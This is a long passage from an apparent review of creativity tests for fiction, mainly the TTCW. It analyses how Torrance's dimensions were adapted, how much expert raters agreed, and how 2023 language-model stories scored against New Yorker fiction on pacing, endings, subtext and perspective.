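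Chakrabarty and colleagues regard the writers' contributions as support for using Torrance's dimensions on fiction. That support is weak because the writers did not choose the dimensions. A professional writer asked for five measures of flexibility in a story will think of some, whether or not flexibility is a natural way to divide the craft.

Six of the eight writers suggested something about character development, but only one, the lecturer, suggested the tests of endings and of emotional flexibility. In all, the lecturer contributed to 10 of the 14 tests.

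### Do the old names still fit?

Originality kept most of its meaning in the story tests, where readers still judge whether something is uncommon. Torrance's scorers look up how many other people gave an answer, whereas a reader of fiction can only compare a story with others they remember, so the judgment depends on how much they have read.

Flexibility has changed more, though it still refers to variety. For Torrance it was the number of categories that a person's ideas fall into, and in the TTCW it is the range of viewpoints, feelings and plot turns inside one story.

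Elaboration fits two of its three tests, those on setting and character, because they reward detail, as Torrance did. The third, rhetorical complexity, is about subtext, the meaning a story leaves unsaid, which a scorer can't credit by counting details.

The five fluency tests check whether a story moves at the right speed, balances scenes with summary, uses figurative language well, ends properly and holds together. None of them measures the number of ideas, which was the original meaning of fluency. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that fluency in writing has always been hard to define, but they don't explain why these five skills belong under it. In ordinary English, a fluent writer has an easy command of language, which would justify at least the test of figurative language. "Craft" would be a clearer name for the group.

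Using the word "fluency" for both measures can make compatible results look contradictory. When Guzik and colleagues gave GPT-4 the Torrance tests, it reached the 99th percentile for fluency. In the same year, Chakrabarty and colleagues gave GPT-4's stories to experts, and the stories passed an average of 38% of the fluency tests. The Torrance score reflects the length of a list, while the story tests assess skill in telling a story.

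The new questions also assess effectiveness, which Torrance's scores mostly leave out. Pacing should feel "appropriate and balanced", and an ending "natural and earned". Plot turns must be "both surprising and appropriate", which is close to the standard definition of creativity. Including effectiveness makes the TTCW a fuller measure of creativity than a count of rare answers, but also harder to distinguish from a measure of good writing.

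### Other ways to adapt fluency

Chakrabarty and colleagues were not the only ones to find that a count of ideas doesn't suit a finished work. Some researchers kept counting but changed what they counted. Kovalkov, Paaßen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Creativity Measurement in Scratch Programs Across Modalities*, worked on Scratch, a programming language for beginners in which users snap together blocks of code and add pictures and sounds. They treat a single project as a collection of parts, which they call concepts, and use distances between the parts:

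- fluency = the sum of each part's distance from an empty product
- flexibility = the sum of the distances between parts, over every pair in both directions, ÷ (number of parts − 1)
- originality = the average distance from typical products

Their example is a figure made from a square, a circle and four triangles. Each shape is at distance 1 from an empty figure, so fluency is 6. A triangle is at distance 1 from a square, because two triangles make a square, and the circle is at distance 2 from both. The figure has four triangle-square pairs (4 × 1), four triangle-circle pairs (4 × 2) and one square-circle pair (2). These distances add up to 14, or 28 counting both directions, and dividing 28 by 5 gives a flexibility of 5.6. For originality, they compare the figure with a house made of one square and one triangle. Four shapes are left over, so the distance is 4.

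If every distance is set to 1, fluency becomes the number of parts and flexibility the number of different parts, so Kovalkov and colleagues present their formulas as a generalisation of Torrance's scores. The arithmetic is right, but Torrance counted the separate ideas a person produced, while Kovalkov and colleagues count the parts of one product.

Their fluency score measures size, with extra credit for harder material. A standard block of code is at distance 3 from nothing, a block from an extension pack at 4, and a user-built block at 5. In practice they square these distances. Across 45 projects, fluency for code ran from 883 to 119,849. Scored this way, almost any novel would score higher on fluency than almost any short story.

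*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of language models for marketing work, defines fluency as the number of distinct ideas, with repetitions and paraphrases counted once. One of its tasks is to write a speculative narrative, which scorers mark only for originality and elaboration, leaving out fluency and flexibility. This seems the right way to treat a story if fluency means a number of ideas.

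Two studies of Persian show that the meaning of fluency is unsettled. Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, studied literary texts that are mostly about a sentence long. They explicitly redefine fluency because Persian writers often pack several ideas into one metaphor, so a count of ideas would be ambiguous and culturally biased. Their three fluency questions are whether the sentence is grammatical, whether it sounds natural to a Persian reader, and whether somebody could use it in a literary text or in conversation.

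They kept some of the counting, as one of their flexibility questions is whether the sentence uses multiple ideas to express its topic. Other questions also moved to a different dimension. Metaphor and similar devices count towards originality in their scheme, but towards fluency in the TTCW.

A year later, all three and one new colleague reused 200 of the same texts but redefined fluency. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, define it as the diversity of ideas that a text uses to convey its topic, which is close to what the earlier study had called flexibility. They drop flexibility because earlier work had found that it overlapped heavily with fluency.

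*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines eight existing creativity tasks and sorts their scores into quality, novelty and diversity. It matches quality to fluency, novelty to originality, and diversity to flexibility. It omits elaboration as a dimension because the current verbal form of the Torrance tests no longer includes a score for it.

Hou and colleagues match fluency with quality. This works well for the TTCW, whose fluency tests are clearly about quality, but badly for Torrance. They describe his fluency as the ability to give coherent, well-formed responses, yet in their instructions for scoring answers to his own tasks, they define it as the number of relevant ideas. Although elaboration has no dimension of its own, they give the amount of detail in those answers as an example of quality. Diversity is also a loose match, because they define it as how much a model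 varies its answers from one to the next, which an expert who reads a single story can't see.

| Source | Meaning of fluency | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | number of relevant ideas | answers to Torrance-style tasks |
| *Creativity Benchmark* | number of distinct ideas | idea lists, but not stories |
| Kovalkov and colleagues | number of parts, weighted by difficulty | Scratch projects |
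| Chakrabarty and colleagues | command of pacing, scene, language, ending and coherence | short stories |
| Tourajmehr and colleagues | correct, natural and usable language | short Persian texts |
| Modarres and colleagues | diversity of ideas | short Persian texts |
| Hou and colleagues | quality in general, but number of ideas on Torrance's tasks | several kinds of task |

Suppose a model writes a long, grammatical, shapeless story about a lost key. Kovalkov and colleagues' formula would give it a high fluency score because it has many parts, and Tourajmehr and colleagues' questions would too because its sentences are correct. Experts using the TTCW would probably fail it on pacing, ending and coherence. These studies define fluency differently, so comparing or averaging their fluency scores would be misleading.

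The meaning of fluency matters less if fluency has little to do with what people call creative, and there is some evidence for this. Modarres and colleagues had five people rate each of their 200 texts from 1 to 3 on overall creativity and several other qualities. Creativity correlated with originality at 0.58, but with fluency at only 0.29 and with elaboration at 0.25. These ratings cover very short texts and use one definition of fluency, so they can't settle the right weights for a short story, but they do give a reason to doubt that fluency should count for more than originality in the total, as it does in the TTCW.

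### The trial with *New Yorker* stories

Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested the questions on 48 stories. Twelve were *New Yorker* stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words, published between August 2020 and May 2023, by writers including Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 summarised each story's plot in one sentence, and people checked the summaries. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 then each wrote a story from every summary, producing the other 36.

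Because the stories shared the same plots, the experts could compare how they were told without also judging plot invention, a known weakness of language models. Chakrabarty and colleagues also matched the stories for length, since readers tend to prefer longer texts. The models usually wrote 20% to 50% less than the prompt required, so the researchers had them lengthen each story, in up to 20 rewrites, until it was within 200 words of the original.

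Stretching the stories removed one unfairness but may have introduced another, because a writer who has finished a 900-word story and must stretch it to 1,800 will probably damage its pacing. One expert complained of machine stories in which the action after the climax "falls...and falls...and then just plateaus". That could be how these models wrote or an effect of the stretching. The trial has no unstretched stories for comparison, so we can't tell which.

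The ten judges were four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers with master's degrees in fiction or poetry. None had helped to write the questions. Each judge received four stories that shared a plot, in random order and without authors' names. The judge read one story and answered the 14 questions about it, with reasons, before going on to the next. At the end the judge ranked the four by preference and guessed whether an experienced writer, an amateur or an AI had written each one. The whole task took two to two and a half hours and paid $80.

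Three experts judged each set of four. With 12 sets, 3 experts, 4 stories and 14 questions, that makes 2,016 answers.

| Average share of tests passed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *The New Yorker* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 10.5% | 38.3% | 44.4% | 91.7% |
| Flexibility | 12.0% | 18.5% | 28.7% | 84.3% |
| Originality | 1.9% | 24.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Elaboration | 9.3% | 23.2% | 26.9% | 81.5% |
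| All 14 tests | 8.7% | 27.9% | 30.0% | 84.7% |

The *New Yorker* stories passed about 12 of the 14 tests on average, compared with about 4 for stories by Claude and GPT-4 and about 1 for those by GPT-3.5. Experts also ranked the *New Yorker* story first in 89% of cases. All three models were superseded long ago, so these 2023 results don't show what current models can do.

Claude's overall lead over GPT-4, about 11 more yes answers out of 504, is too small to mean much. The results by dimension are more informative than the total, because Claude was ahead on three dimensions and GPT-4 was well ahead on originality.

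Experts correctly attributed more than 80% of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stories to an AI. Each expert judged 3.6 sets of stories on average and had to guess the authors at the end of each set, so most knew from their second set onwards that some stories might be machine-written. Prejudice against AI could therefore have lowered the marks.

Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that the experts, when asked how they told the difference, pointed to weaknesses such as poor endings, empty metaphors and a lack of subtext, not just quirks of grammar. Their results are stronger evidence against the objection, because experts more often took Claude's stories for an amateur's work than for a machine's. If prejudice against AI had driven the marks, Claude should have scored well above GPT-4, but it finished only two points ahead.

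### How much did the experts agree?

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' agreement on individual questions as moderate (average kappa 0.41) and the correlation between their total numbers of tests passed as strong (0.69). Experts often disagreed about which tests a story passed but gave it a similar total. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore recommend that one expert answer all 14 questions about a story, rather than splitting the questions among several experts.

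These figures look less reassuring given the large differences between the four sources. Experts answered yes to the question on pacing for 8% of GPT-3.5's stories, 53% of GPT-4's, 61% of Claude's and 94% of *The New Yorker*'s. Two readers who said yes at random at those rates, whatever the individual story, would agree about 69% of the time. The chance level used to calculate kappa is 50%, so their kappa would be 0.19 ÷ 0.50, or 0.38. The experts' actual kappa on this question was 0.39.

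The same calculation for all 14 questions gives an average kappa of 0.40, almost exactly the same as the experts'. The results vary by test, and the experts did much better than the imaginary readers on originality in theme. On average, though, the published figures give hardly any evidence that experts agreed on, for example, which of Claude's 12 stories had better pacing or better endings.

The correlation between totals has the same weakness. If each expert's total for a story were just the average for its source plus a random error of about 2.7 tests, two experts' totals would correlate at 0.69.

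The trial shows that experts can use the TTCW to distinguish admired published fiction from the machine stories of 2023. It is much weaker evidence that they can use the test to rank stories of similar quality, a harder task that researchers face when comparing two good models or two drafts of one story.

### Objections to the test

Six of the eight writers who supplied the questions taught or studied creative writing at a university. Chakrabarty and colleagues concede that the panel's "highbrow" background may have biased the test toward Western literary taste and against other traditions, and they don't claim that the test is universal. They hired ten new people for the trial, hoping to show that any expert could use the questions, and most of those who commented found the questions thorough. But the new experts were university teachers, literary agents and holders of writing degrees, so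 their backgrounds were much like the panel's.

*The New Yorker* also influenced every stage. The writers refined their suggestions while reading one of its stories, the human stories in the trial all came from it, and the prompt told the models to write "a New Yorker-style story". So the trial partly shows that the magazine's stories do well on a test that its fiction helped to shape. The test reflects more than the magazine's taste, since its stories still failed about 15% of the time, but a trial with prize-winning crime or science fiction would have been informative.

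Another problem is that some tests may overlap. One expert found it hard to discuss pacing without discussing scene and summary, which is a separate test, and another saw an overlap between literary devices and originality in thought. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that stories that pass one test are probably more likely to pass others, and say they didn't measure how much more likely. This matters for a total score, because if two tests amount to the same judgement, a story gains or loses two points for one quality. The expert who raised the point about pacing thought some repetition helped to give a fuller picture, which is fair for feedback to a writer but less so for a score.

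The set of tests may also need one for voice, a narrator's consistent and distinctive manner. Two of the ten experts noted the absence of such a test, and one called voice a crucial part of high-quality writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest adding one.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which re-examines several collections of judgements on AI writing, lists further limits of the trial. Yes-or-no answers may miss shades of quality. One of the ten experts reported that some stories were excellent even though they didn't strictly pass certain questions, such as the ones on multiple viewpoints or unusual form. The one-sentence plot may also have kept the models from inventing something different, though it could also have helped them, because it gave them a premise that a professional had thought of and an editor had chosen.

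The trial's most serious limit is its choice of human stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the *New Yorker* stories as an upper bound on creativity. This comparison is useful because earlier studies had mostly compared models with one another, which can't show how far the best of them is from excellent human writing. But because the human stories were all by famous writers, the trial may overstate the gap between people and machines, as *The Reader is the Metric* notes. Guzik and colleagues found GPT-4 far ahead of undergraduates, whereas this trial compared it with writers such as Murakami and Ernaux, which probably explains some of the difference in results.

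Chakrabarty and colleagues considered adding amateur stories but decided against it. They would have had to find 12 amateurs to write from the plots and pay experts to read more stories. It is also unclear who counts as an amateur when many successful writers have other jobs. Recruiting online risked collecting machine-written stories, since another group had estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on such platforms were using language models for their tasks. These practical reasons are reasonable, but without amateur stories, nobody can tell whether 4 passes out of 14 is a poor result or about what a keen amateur would get.

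## What do narrative pacing and the other fluency and elaboration tests capture?

The five fluency questions in the TTCW cover pacing, the balance between scene and exposition, literary devices, the ending and coherence. The three elaboration questions cover setting, character and subtext. In the 2023 trial, Chakrabarty and colleagues gave the experts each question with a short explanation that GPT-4 had drafted and three specialists had checked.

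Each percentage in the table is the share of 36 expert answers that were yes. The first kappa is the experts' actual agreement, and the second is the agreement that random answers at each source's average yes rate would give.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *The New Yorker* | Kappa | Kappa from averages alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 8.3% | 52.8% | 61.1% | 94.4% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
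| Scene and exposition | 8.3% | 50.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Literary devices | 5.6% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 88.9% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ending | 8.3% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 91.7% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Coherence | 22.2% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 91.7% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Setting | 16.7% | 41.7% | 58.3% | 94.4% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Character | 8.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 61.1% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Subtext | 2.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 88.9% | 0.66 | 0.65 |

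Subtext seems to have by far the best agreement, but nearly all of that agreement comes from the gap between the magazine and the machines. The experts did noticeably better than random answers would only on character.

### Pacing

Pacing compares story time, which is the time that passes for the characters, with the length of the text that describes it. A writer can compress ten years into a paragraph or spend a page on the second before a dropped glass hits the floor. A simple measure is the number of minutes narrated per 100 words:

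pace = minutes of story time ÷ number of words × 100

Suppose two writers each use 1,000 words to tell the same story. In the story, Ana drives to her dead father's house, clears it out, finds a letter from him, phones her brother about it and drives home.

| Scene | Minutes | Version A, words | Version A, pace | Version B, words | Version B, pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive there | 120 | 200 | 60 | 50 | 240 |
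| Clearing the house | 360 | 400 | 90 | 100 | 360 |
| The letter | 5 | 100 | 5 | 400 | 1.25 |
| The phone call | 10 | 100 | 10 | 400 | 2.5 |
| Drive home | 120 | 200 | 60 | 50 | 240 |
| Whole story | 615 | 1,000 | 61.5 | 1,000 | 61.5 |

The average pace is identical, but Version A spends 800 words on driving and clearing, while Version B spends 800 words on the letter and the call. Most readers would probably prefer B, but the pace figures don't show which version is better. If the story is about grief, the hours among the father's belongings may be its centre, and A may be better. A version that spent 800 words on the two drives would be dull, though its pace would also vary a good deal.

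Chakrabarty and colleagues had experts judge whether the stretching and compression of time in a story felt appropriate. The experts praised stories that varied their rhythm, used language economically and moved skilfully between past and present. They failed stories for jarring jumps in time, overlong descriptions and events that seemed randomly ordered. One expert noticed that some machine stories sped through time after the first scene, and another noticed that long periods passed in a loop of similar events.

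Ideas about the right pace also change. *Time Passages* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes work by the literary scholar Ted Underwood in which readers estimated how much time passes in 1,000 passages of fiction. The time covered by a typical 250 words fell from about a day in the 1700s to about an hour, or from 576 minutes per 100 words to 24. *Why Literary Time Is Measured in Minutes* (Underwood, 2018) traces critics' preference for brief, intense moments to this change in fiction itself. An expert who finds Version B well paced is partly applying a modern taste.

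Underwood (2023), in *Using GPT-4 to measure the passage of time in fiction*, later used a language model to make the estimates. This makes the minutes easy to obtain, but leaves open whether the writer spent the words in the right places. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) still uses the TTCW question for that judgement. It applies the question to stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words, much longer than those in the 2023 trial, with a prompt to list the scenes that stretch or compress time and argue whether each succeeds.

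### Turning points and emotional intensity

Another approach is to locate the important events in a story. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, collected 819 synopses of lesser-known films from Wikipedia. For each film, GPT-4 wrote another synopsis from a reworded title, the opening situation and the genre. Sixteen people who had studied English or had experience analysing stories then annotated 440 of the synopses, with three people annotating each.

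They marked five turning points: the opportunity that starts the story, the change of plans, the point of no return, the major setback and the climax. The position of a turning point is its sentence number divided by the total number of sentences in the story, so a climax in sentence 30 of 40 is at 0.75.

Human and GPT-4 synopses reached the first three turning points at about the same positions, but the setback and climax came earlier in GPT-4's. The expert who complained that machine stories plateau after the climax may have noticed the same pattern.

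Tian and colleagues also measured arousal, the intensity of an emotion. They had GPT-4 choose three adjectives for the main character's feelings in each sentence, then looked up each adjective's arousal score, from 0 to 1, in a dictionary of scored words. Averaged over many stories, arousal was higher throughout the human stories, and the gap widened in the second half. They treat this as a sign of suspense, but the scores cover only the character's feelings, and a character can be terrified while the reader knows what will happen.

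A bigger problem with the comparison is that a Wikipedia synopsis of about 700 words is a volunteer's summary, and its proportions differ from the film's. So the study compares how Wikipedia's editors and GPT-4 pace a summary, and its findings may not carry over to full prose. The study covers only one model, writing in English. Annotators also found the turning points hard to locate. In one test, people identified the exact sentence 46.6% of the time.

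A second experiment gives better evidence that turning points matter to readers. Tian and colleagues had a model write stories from an ordinary outline, and from an outline in which it had first marked the point of no return, the setback and the climax. A third set used a setback and climax written by people. Judges who ranked the three versions for suspense put the ordinary outline first 7.9% of the time and last 82% of the time. Stories with the model's own turning points came first 48.3% of the time, and those with the human ones 46.1%. Planning these moments seems to have helped a great deal, whether the model or people wrote them.

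### A hundred guesses at the ending

In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure a story's tension by how hard its ending is to guess, using their 100-Endings method.

1. A program splits the story into sentences. It starts measuring when 10% of the text is visible and stops at 99%, skipping points that follow a very short sentence.
2. At each point, Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, reads the story so far and describes how it will end. It does this 100 separate times, at a high randomness setting so that the guesses vary.
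3. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each guess with the rest of the real story and answers yes or no to whether they match.
4. The share of guesses that don't match is the miss rate at that point, and the story's score is the average over all points.

In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a married man walks a woman home through the snow and sees her apartment, but they part without an affair. With 91% of the text visible, 45 of the 100 guesses were still wrong, a miss rate of 0.45.

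| Stories | Number | Miss rate, whole story | Miss rate, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker*, 1945–2019 | 261 | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur) | 100 | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| StoryStar (amateur) | 100 | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten leading language models | 320 | 0.630 | 0.215 |

The averages for whole stories are fairly close, but the difference is much larger in the last fifth, where the model guessed the machine stories' endings about four times out of five.

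*New Yorker* stories were on average more than twice as long as the machine stories, and a longer story may leave more room for a wrong guess. Sui and colleagues controlled for length and still found that the machine stories scored about 0.10 lower. The machine stories also scored lower within the genres the researchers could match. For example, love stories from *The New Yorker* averaged 0.746, while the models' romances averaged 0.564.

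The measurement is also repeatable, with averages within about 0.002 of each other across four complete runs on the same 32 stories. Measuring a story takes about three minutes of computing, whereas an expert applying the TTCW takes half an hour and costs $20.

It is less certain whether the miss rate measures tension. Sui and colleagues see it as a point in the method's favour that it ranks *The New Yorker*'s stories highest, whereas EQ-Bench's model judge had ranked machine stories above them. This is a reasonable check, but it will not convince someone who doubts that the magazine's stories are more tense.

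In a small direct check against readers, five humanities scholars rated the tension of six machine-written stories from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the miss rate, but six stories are too few to distinguish this from chance. The most informative comparison is between two stories with nearly identical miss rates, 0.865 and 0.858, because readers gave one an average of 2.6 and the other 4.8. An ending can be hard to guess because the writer has withheld something or because the plot makes little sense, and Sui and colleagues call unpredictability necessary but not sufficient for tension.

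A story may not need a high miss rate to be creative. Joy Williams's *New Yorker* story "The Fellow" has a talking dog and a guest who disappears during a flood, yet its miss rate is only 0.403, far below the machine average. Sui and colleagues attribute this to its minimal plot and note that its miss rate keeps rising and falling sharply. To capture such stories, they use a second score, the share of points at which the miss-rate curve sharply reverses, but longer stories tend to score higher on it.

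The yes-or-no judgements are another weak point. Sui and colleagues describe a strict standard under which vague similarity is not enough, but the prompt they print tells the judge to accept a guess that captures the "general direction" of the story. Three of the scholars checked 600 guesses against the strict standard. Their average kappa with one another was 0.40, and the judge's average kappa with them was 0.26. In the last third of the stories, where the scholars agreed most (0.50), the judge matched their shared verdicts least well (0.27). The gap between *The New Yorker* and the machines is widest in roughly the same part, so its exact size is doubtful.

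Using one language model to guess the endings of stories by others may also bias the results. Sui and colleagues avoided having any model guess at its own stories, but models train on much the same text and may have similar tendencies, so a machine story could be easier for Qwen to predict than for a human reader. On the other hand, Qwen may have seen some of the *New Yorker* stories in training, which would make the magazine's stories look more predictable than they are.

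Better instructions can raise a model's scores. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from a detailed plan of what to reveal and what to withhold, its average miss rate rose from 0.606 to 0.749, close to the magazine's. In the last fifth, it rose from 0.137 to 0.340, still far short of the magazine's 0.607.

The method covers only short fiction of up to 5,000 words, because almost nobody could guess the end of a novel from its first chapter. It also treats every reader as a first-time reader. Underwood (2024) raises the old question of how people can enjoy re-reading a book if suspense depends on not knowing what will happen. Version B of Ana's story might be just as gripping to someone who already knows what is in the letter, but counting wrong guesses would not show it.

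### Scene and exposition

A scene shows events as they happen, usually with action and dialogue. Exposition or summary reports them more briefly or supplies background. As measured in the Ana example, a scene covers few minutes per 100 words and a summary covers many, so this test overlaps heavily with pacing. The pass rates for the two tests are almost the same for every source. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as a sign of strong correlation, though the rates could in principle match even if different stories passed each test.

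The experts failed machine stories for relying on summary that left the narrative ungrounded, for shifting abruptly between scene and summary, and for scenes too brief to have any effect. They passed stories that mixed vivid scenes with concise summary.

Chakrabarty and colleagues concede that the question may count against experimental work. Jamaica Kincaid's "Girl" consists almost entirely of a mother's instructions to her daughter, in one long sentence. It has hardly any balance of scene and summary, but it is one of the most admired short stories of its period.

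The wording makes the problem worse. In their list of the 14 tests, Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this one as asking whether the writer shows awareness of the balance, and "Girl" could pass because its imbalance is plainly deliberate. The experts, however, had to answer whether the story has an appropriate balance "or it relies on one of the elements heavily". A strict reader would fail "Girl" on that question, and a literal-minded one might not know what a yes means, since the question offers two alternatives but asks for a yes or no. The wording may be one reason for the low kappa of 0.27.

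### Endings

The experts judged whether each ending felt "natural and earned" or arbitrary and abrupt. They failed endings that came too suddenly, moralised, stated the theme outright or were unrealistically happy. One expert described machine stories that kept widening in scope towards the end and moved away from the characters to talk about their legacy and the community.

GPT-4's synopses in Tian and colleagues' study also tend toward happy endings. The hero's fortunes simply decline in 1.3% of them, compared with 14.6% of the human synopses.

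The explanation that the experts read partly supports the objection that the test excludes open endings, because it describes a strong ending as one that offers closure and ties up the central conflicts. Updike's story would do badly by that standard, and so would Bertolt Brecht's plays, which Chakrabarty and colleagues mention for deliberately denying the audience an emotional release.

The experts don't seem to have applied the explanation so literally. They passed 91.7% of the *New Yorker* endings, and their reasons included "leaving room for interpretation". They also counted definitive endings against a story on the subtext test. According to *StoryScope* (2026), a comparison of human and AI fiction, human authors are more comfortable with ambiguous endings, so the human stories would have scored lower if the experts had insisted on closure. The risk is greater with a less experienced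 reader or a model judge, because either may apply the explanation literally.

### Literary devices and coherence

The question on literary devices is whether the story makes sophisticated use of idiom, metaphor or allusion. If experts applied it literally, a good story in plain prose would fail. In practice, they seem to have judged whether the writer controlled the language. They praised stories for using such devices sparingly and for drawing their strength from character and plot. They failed machine stories for figurative language that was overwrought or meant nothing, such as laughter that turned into "an embrace of the sun's atmosphere".

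Claude passed this test 13.9% of the time and GPT-4 36.1%, but Claude did better on the other four fluency tests.

GPT-3.5's best result was for coherence, at only 22.2%. Its grammar was usually sound, but the experts complained of contradictory details, undeveloped plot points and elements introduced without explanation, like the "terrible beasts" that appeared in one story for half a paragraph and then vanished.

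Readers judged whether the parts of the story form a "unified, engaging, and satisfying whole", which combines three questions. A reader who found a story unified but boring had to choose one answer. The lecturer who suggested this test thought that great writing tends towards unity. That view is reasonable, but it would count against a deliberately fragmentary story.

### Setting, character and subtext

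For setting, the experts judged whether the writer made the fictional world believable "at the sensory level". Their explanation covered the five senses, with examples such as colours, textures and smells. Stories passed for specific details seen from a particular character's point of view, and failed for heavy imagery that never grounded the reader in a real place. GPT-4 and Claude did well by their own standards, with pass rates of 41.7% and 58.3%.

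They may have done well partly because language models readily supply sensory detail. *StoryScope* found smell-based imagery in 82% of AI stories, more than in human ones. The AI stories described a tightening chest, cold sweat and dimming lamplight where a human writer might say that a character felt afraid. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) counted mentions of "perceived space", roughly the surroundings as someone in the story perceives them. Four models mentioned it two to four times as often as human authors in English, but three of the four were close to the human rate in German.

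Results on the subtext test show most clearly that a story can be detailed without having depth. Claude's stories passed the setting test 58.3% of the time and the subtext test 5.6% of the time, while stories from *The New Yorker* passed each about nine times in ten.

The *New Yorker* story "Certain European Movies" follows a couple on their last trip to the beach. The man asks whether she saw him jump off a rock. She didn't, and he hasn't noticed that she went into the water too. One expert saw in this exchange a deep disconnection that neither of them mentions. In what appears to be a machine-written version of the same plot, a character asks, "How do we navigate this complexity without unraveling everything we've built?" The same expert called such lines clumsy exposition aimed at the reader, a problem that more description of the beach would not fix.

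*StoryScope* reports the same fault in later AI fiction, which tends to spell out its themes instead of leaving readers to infer them. Some automatic scorers measure elaboration by counting words, which would miss this fault and might even lead to higher scores for it.

The subtext question is awkwardly worded. The experts had to judge whether the story had passages with subtext and, if so, whether the subtext enriched the setting or felt forced. A "no" could mean that there was no subtext or that it was bad, and only the written reasons show which. For machine stories, the reason given was mostly that there was none.

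*New Yorker* stories passed the character test 61.1% of the time, their lowest rate on any of the 14 tests. The question requires that every character have the right degree of complexity and that none exist just to serve the plot, which is difficult in 1,500 words. The explanation also describes adding depth to flat characters as a strength. Several experts were more lenient and accepted a flat character who suited the story. They failed machine stories for stereotypes, unclear motives and people who appeared and then disappeared without affecting anything.

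### Craft or creativity?

None of the eight questions is about whether the story contains anything new. A skilled writer could retell "Little Red Riding Hood" without adding an idea of their own and still give it good pacing, a sensible mix of scene and summary, an earned ending, a coherent plot and a vivid forest. The tests for these five qualities therefore measure competent craft. The character test mostly measures craft too, because a writer can make the grandmother believable without inventing much, although giving the wolf a convincing inner life would take some imagination.

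The tests of literary devices and subtext come closer to measuring creativity. A good metaphor usually connects things the reader hadn't connected before. The writers who proposed the literary devices test wanted metaphors that were "surprising" as well as skilled, but the final question kept only "sophisticated". Subtext also takes invention, since the writer must find words and actions that imply something without stating it, though a practised writer can do this by formula.

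The 2023 results offer some support for this division. Claude passed the six craft tests 47% of the time and GPT-4 36%. GPT-4 did better on literary devices and subtext, with 24% (17 of 72) to Claude's 10% (7 of 72), and also led on the originality tests. The evidence is thin because the counts for literary devices and subtext are small.

The 100-Endings score measures surprise but not whether the surprise makes sense. The pacing question has the opposite gap, since it assesses whether the handling of time suits the story, however familiar the story is. A high miss rate would mean more for a story that experts had also passed on pacing and coherence. The TTCW total can also rise without any surprise. The retold "Little Red Riding Hood" could earn six of the 14 points for craft alone, twice as many as a story can earn for originality.

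## What do the flexibility and originality tests capture, from perspective to form?

The other six questions in the TTCW are about variety and novelty, three under flexibility and three under originality. The table has the same columns as the one for fluency and elaboration, and the last column shows the agreement that random answers would give.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *The New Yorker* | Kappa | Kappa from averages alone |
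|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective and voice | 8.3% | 16.7% | 19.4% | 72.2% | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Emotional range | 16.7% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 91.7% | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Plot turns | 11.1% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 88.9% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Theme | 0% | 19.4% | 11.1% | 75.0% | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Thought | 2.8% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 91.7% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Form | 2.8% | 8.3% | 0% | 63.9% | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Perspective and theme were the only tests on which the experts agreed clearly more than the source averages alone would produce. On the other four, there is little sign that they agreed about particular stories from the same source.

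### Perspective and voice

For this test, experts judged whether a story offers diverse perspectives and whether it presents the viewpoints of any unlikeable characters "convincingly and accurately". They did not count narrators, despite the test's name. The explanation they read was mostly about the unlikeable characters. According to it, a good writer can make the motives of a character readers find repugnant believable without endorsing them.

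Literary theorists, following Gérard Genette, distinguish between who speaks in a story and who sees. *FocalLens* (2026) gives the example of a woman called Samantha, who looks at a broken vase and feels guilty. A third-person narrator speaks, but the reader perceives the vase through Samantha. *NarraBench* (2025), a framework for testing how well models handle narrative, calls this focalization.

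One narrator can therefore give a reader several viewpoints. If Ana tells the story of clearing her dead father's house, and her brother's replies on the phone reveal that he remembers a much harsher man, the story has two perspectives and one narrator. A story with five narrators who all thought alike would do worse. The experts passed stories that briefly implied other people's views, and failed those in which the narrator's view crowded out everyone else's.

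Chakrabarty and colleagues concede that stories with a single viewpoint still start at a disadvantage. One of the *New Yorker* stories in the trial follows a solitary man who finds a car crash in the mountains and waits beside the dead woman, telling stories from his past. There is hardly anyone else in the story whose perspective could differ from his. A strict reader would have to count this as a fault, though many good short stories depend on a narrow focus.

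Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested unlikeable viewpoints directly. They chose 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Each model received a character profile and a scene, and had to play the part. A model judge then listed the lapses from character and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score rewards longer performances slightly, because they leave more room for error:

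score = 5 − 0.5 × (sum of ratings) − 0.1 × (highest rating) + 0.15 × (number of speeches)

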